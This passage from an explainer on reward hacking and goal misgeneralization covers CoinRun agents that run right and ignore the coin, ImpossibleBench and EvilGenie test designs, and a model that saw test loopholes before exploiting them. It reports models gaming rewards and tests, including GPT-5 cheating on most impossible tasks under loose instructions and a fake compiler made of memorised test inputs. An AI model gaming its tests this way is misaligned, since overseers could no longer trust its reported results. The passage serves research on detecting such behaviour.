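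A low rate of exploitation early in training does not show when exploitation will become common. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit the reward. In its coding experiments, a higher starting rate did not necessarily lead to an earlier onset. *SimHack* instead predicts the onset by simulating a planned run from a few earlier ones. Beigi and colleagues predicted it by asking the model, at intervals during training, whether given solutions were correct, whether a weak test would accept them and why. The model's answers showed that it understood the loopholes about 40 steps before it regularly used them. When the researchers switched to a correct reward, the cheating almost stopped, but the model's answers hardly changed. The cheating returned much faster than it had first appeared when they restored the flawed reward.

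### A coin that was always on the right

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right end. The agents received 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

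The reward was correct, because the learner earned it by reaching the coin, wherever the coin was. But on every training level, going to the coin and going right earned the same reward, so the two were tied, like weight and colour in the parcel example. Such a tie has no visible effect until conditions change, and by then training has usually stopped.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an even clearer example of a correct reward that did not stop an agent from behaving wrongly. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and it trained alongside a partner that always took the right route. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong route, the agent followed it and received repeated negative rewards. The agent could observe these rewards, but it had never needed to leave its partner in response to them, and they no longer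 changed its policy.

Calculating the training reward in the new situation helps distinguish a misgeneralised goal from a misspecified reward. The coin agent scores badly because its reward still depends on getting the coin, which it missed. The hovering hand would still score well with the same camera and judges, because its reward was wrong from the start.

More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them, and to pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on 25-step games rarely reached a point where no monsters were left, and it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step games switched to apples.

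But a few counterexamples are not always enough. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for the corner even after researchers varied the cheese's position within a small region there. Ties can also arise between a goal and a step towards it. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained where keys were scarce, and in mazes with more keys than chests it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

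None of this requires reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten examples of asking the user for two unknown values and then working out a sum. When the model was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, it often still asked the user what 6 was.

### Changing something that should not matter

Anyone watching could see that the bicycle was riding in circles. When the behaviour looks right from outside, researchers have usually exposed the strategy by changing a condition that the intended strategy does not depend on. An agent that has learned to pursue the coin should reach it wherever it is. If Hans could add, he should have answered correctly whether or not the questioner knew the answer, and an oscillator should not respond to someone reaching towards it.

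ImpossibleBench reverses the test by making the intended strategy fail.

| Change | Intended strategy | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Move the coin | Still works | Fails |
| Make the tests contradict the instructions | Fails | May still work |

Both tests require a clear idea of the intended strategy. Zhong and colleagues had to make sure that their altered tests were impossible to pass honestly. For the tasks from real software projects, they ran each altered test on the original correct solution and on the unchanged code, and discarded any test that either one passed.

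The experimenter also has to guess which condition matters. Layzell swapped the transistors in his NOT gate and learned nothing, because the circuit depended on the oscilloscope. In CoinRun, moving the coin showed that the agents were not looking for it, but left open whether they were going right or going to the wall at the end. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going. But the part of the same network that estimated future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So even for one trained agent, there may be no single answer to what it learned to pursue.

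A change can reveal a learner's goal only if it leaves the learner's abilities intact. When Shah and colleagues turned their agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. The intended strategy does not depend on the picture's orientation, but the agent's ability to navigate did, so the failure gave no information about its goal. Replacing the partner was more informative because the agent could still navigate around the spheres well.

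Someone also has to measure the result without relying on the observer that may be at fault. If Luo and colleagues had scored the drawer robot with Robometer, they would have seen only improvement. A partial success also has to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a program that just moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive, not because it was seeking the coin.

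A failure under the changed condition can also come from an ordinary bug, as with the hidden tests in EvilGenie. Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests add no new requirements, so a correct program should pass both the visible and hidden sets. For example, if the visible tests check that a database can join tables and group rows, a hidden test does both in a single query. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap between the two scores as reward hacking. Some of it clearly was, including a supposed compiler that consisted of 2,900 lines of memorised test inputs. The rest may include ordinary bugs. The finding that stronger models exploit less may therefore partly reflect that they write better programs.

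The test will not catch every bad strategy. The hand could have hovered in front of the object wherever the object was, and the seekers rode boxes in every arena, so changing the object's position or the arena would not reveal these exploits. With capable models, the test itself may also affect how they behave. GPT-5 cheated on more than 85 per cent of one set of impossible tasks under loose instructions, but on only 1 per cent when the instructions told it to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. A cheating rate from such a benchmark therefore applies to a model under particular instructions.

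### Ingenuity or defect

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the same exploit can be good or bad, depending on what the designer wants. An agent that finds a loophole in an Atari game shows that its learning algorithm works, which is good for someone developing such algorithms, since the aim was to score as highly as possible. But an arm that flips bricks is useless to someone who wants them stacked. The evolutionary roboticists who hoped for unforeseen solutions also had cause to be pleased, since there is less reason to use learning if the designer already knows the best strategy.

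Some people see unforeseen strategies as the point of learning. They are right if the reward ranks the strategies the learner can find as the designer would, and if whatever the successful strategy relies on is still there when people use it. AlphaGo's Move 37 met both conditions. The rules of Go settle who has won, nobody wanted anything from the game except a win, and the board in the match was the same as in training. Nolfi's robot also met them, as long as its sensors, the walls and the cylinder stayed much the same.

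Even a clever strategy is a defect if either condition fails. The flipped brick fails because of its reward, and the coin agent fails because its strategy relied on where the coin was. Box surfing is a defect only if someone wants to use the policy outside the simulator.

We cannot decide between the two views by how surprising a strategy is. Move 37 looked like a mistake to some players, and the robot that opened the wrong drawer moved much like one that opened the right drawer. Someone has to check the result, including against what the designer cares about beyond the task. Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to a person's broader values, because the two never rank all possible policies in the same order.

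In practice, the ranking only has to be right for strategies the learner might find, but Pan and colleagues' larger networks adopted a strategy that their smaller networks had not.
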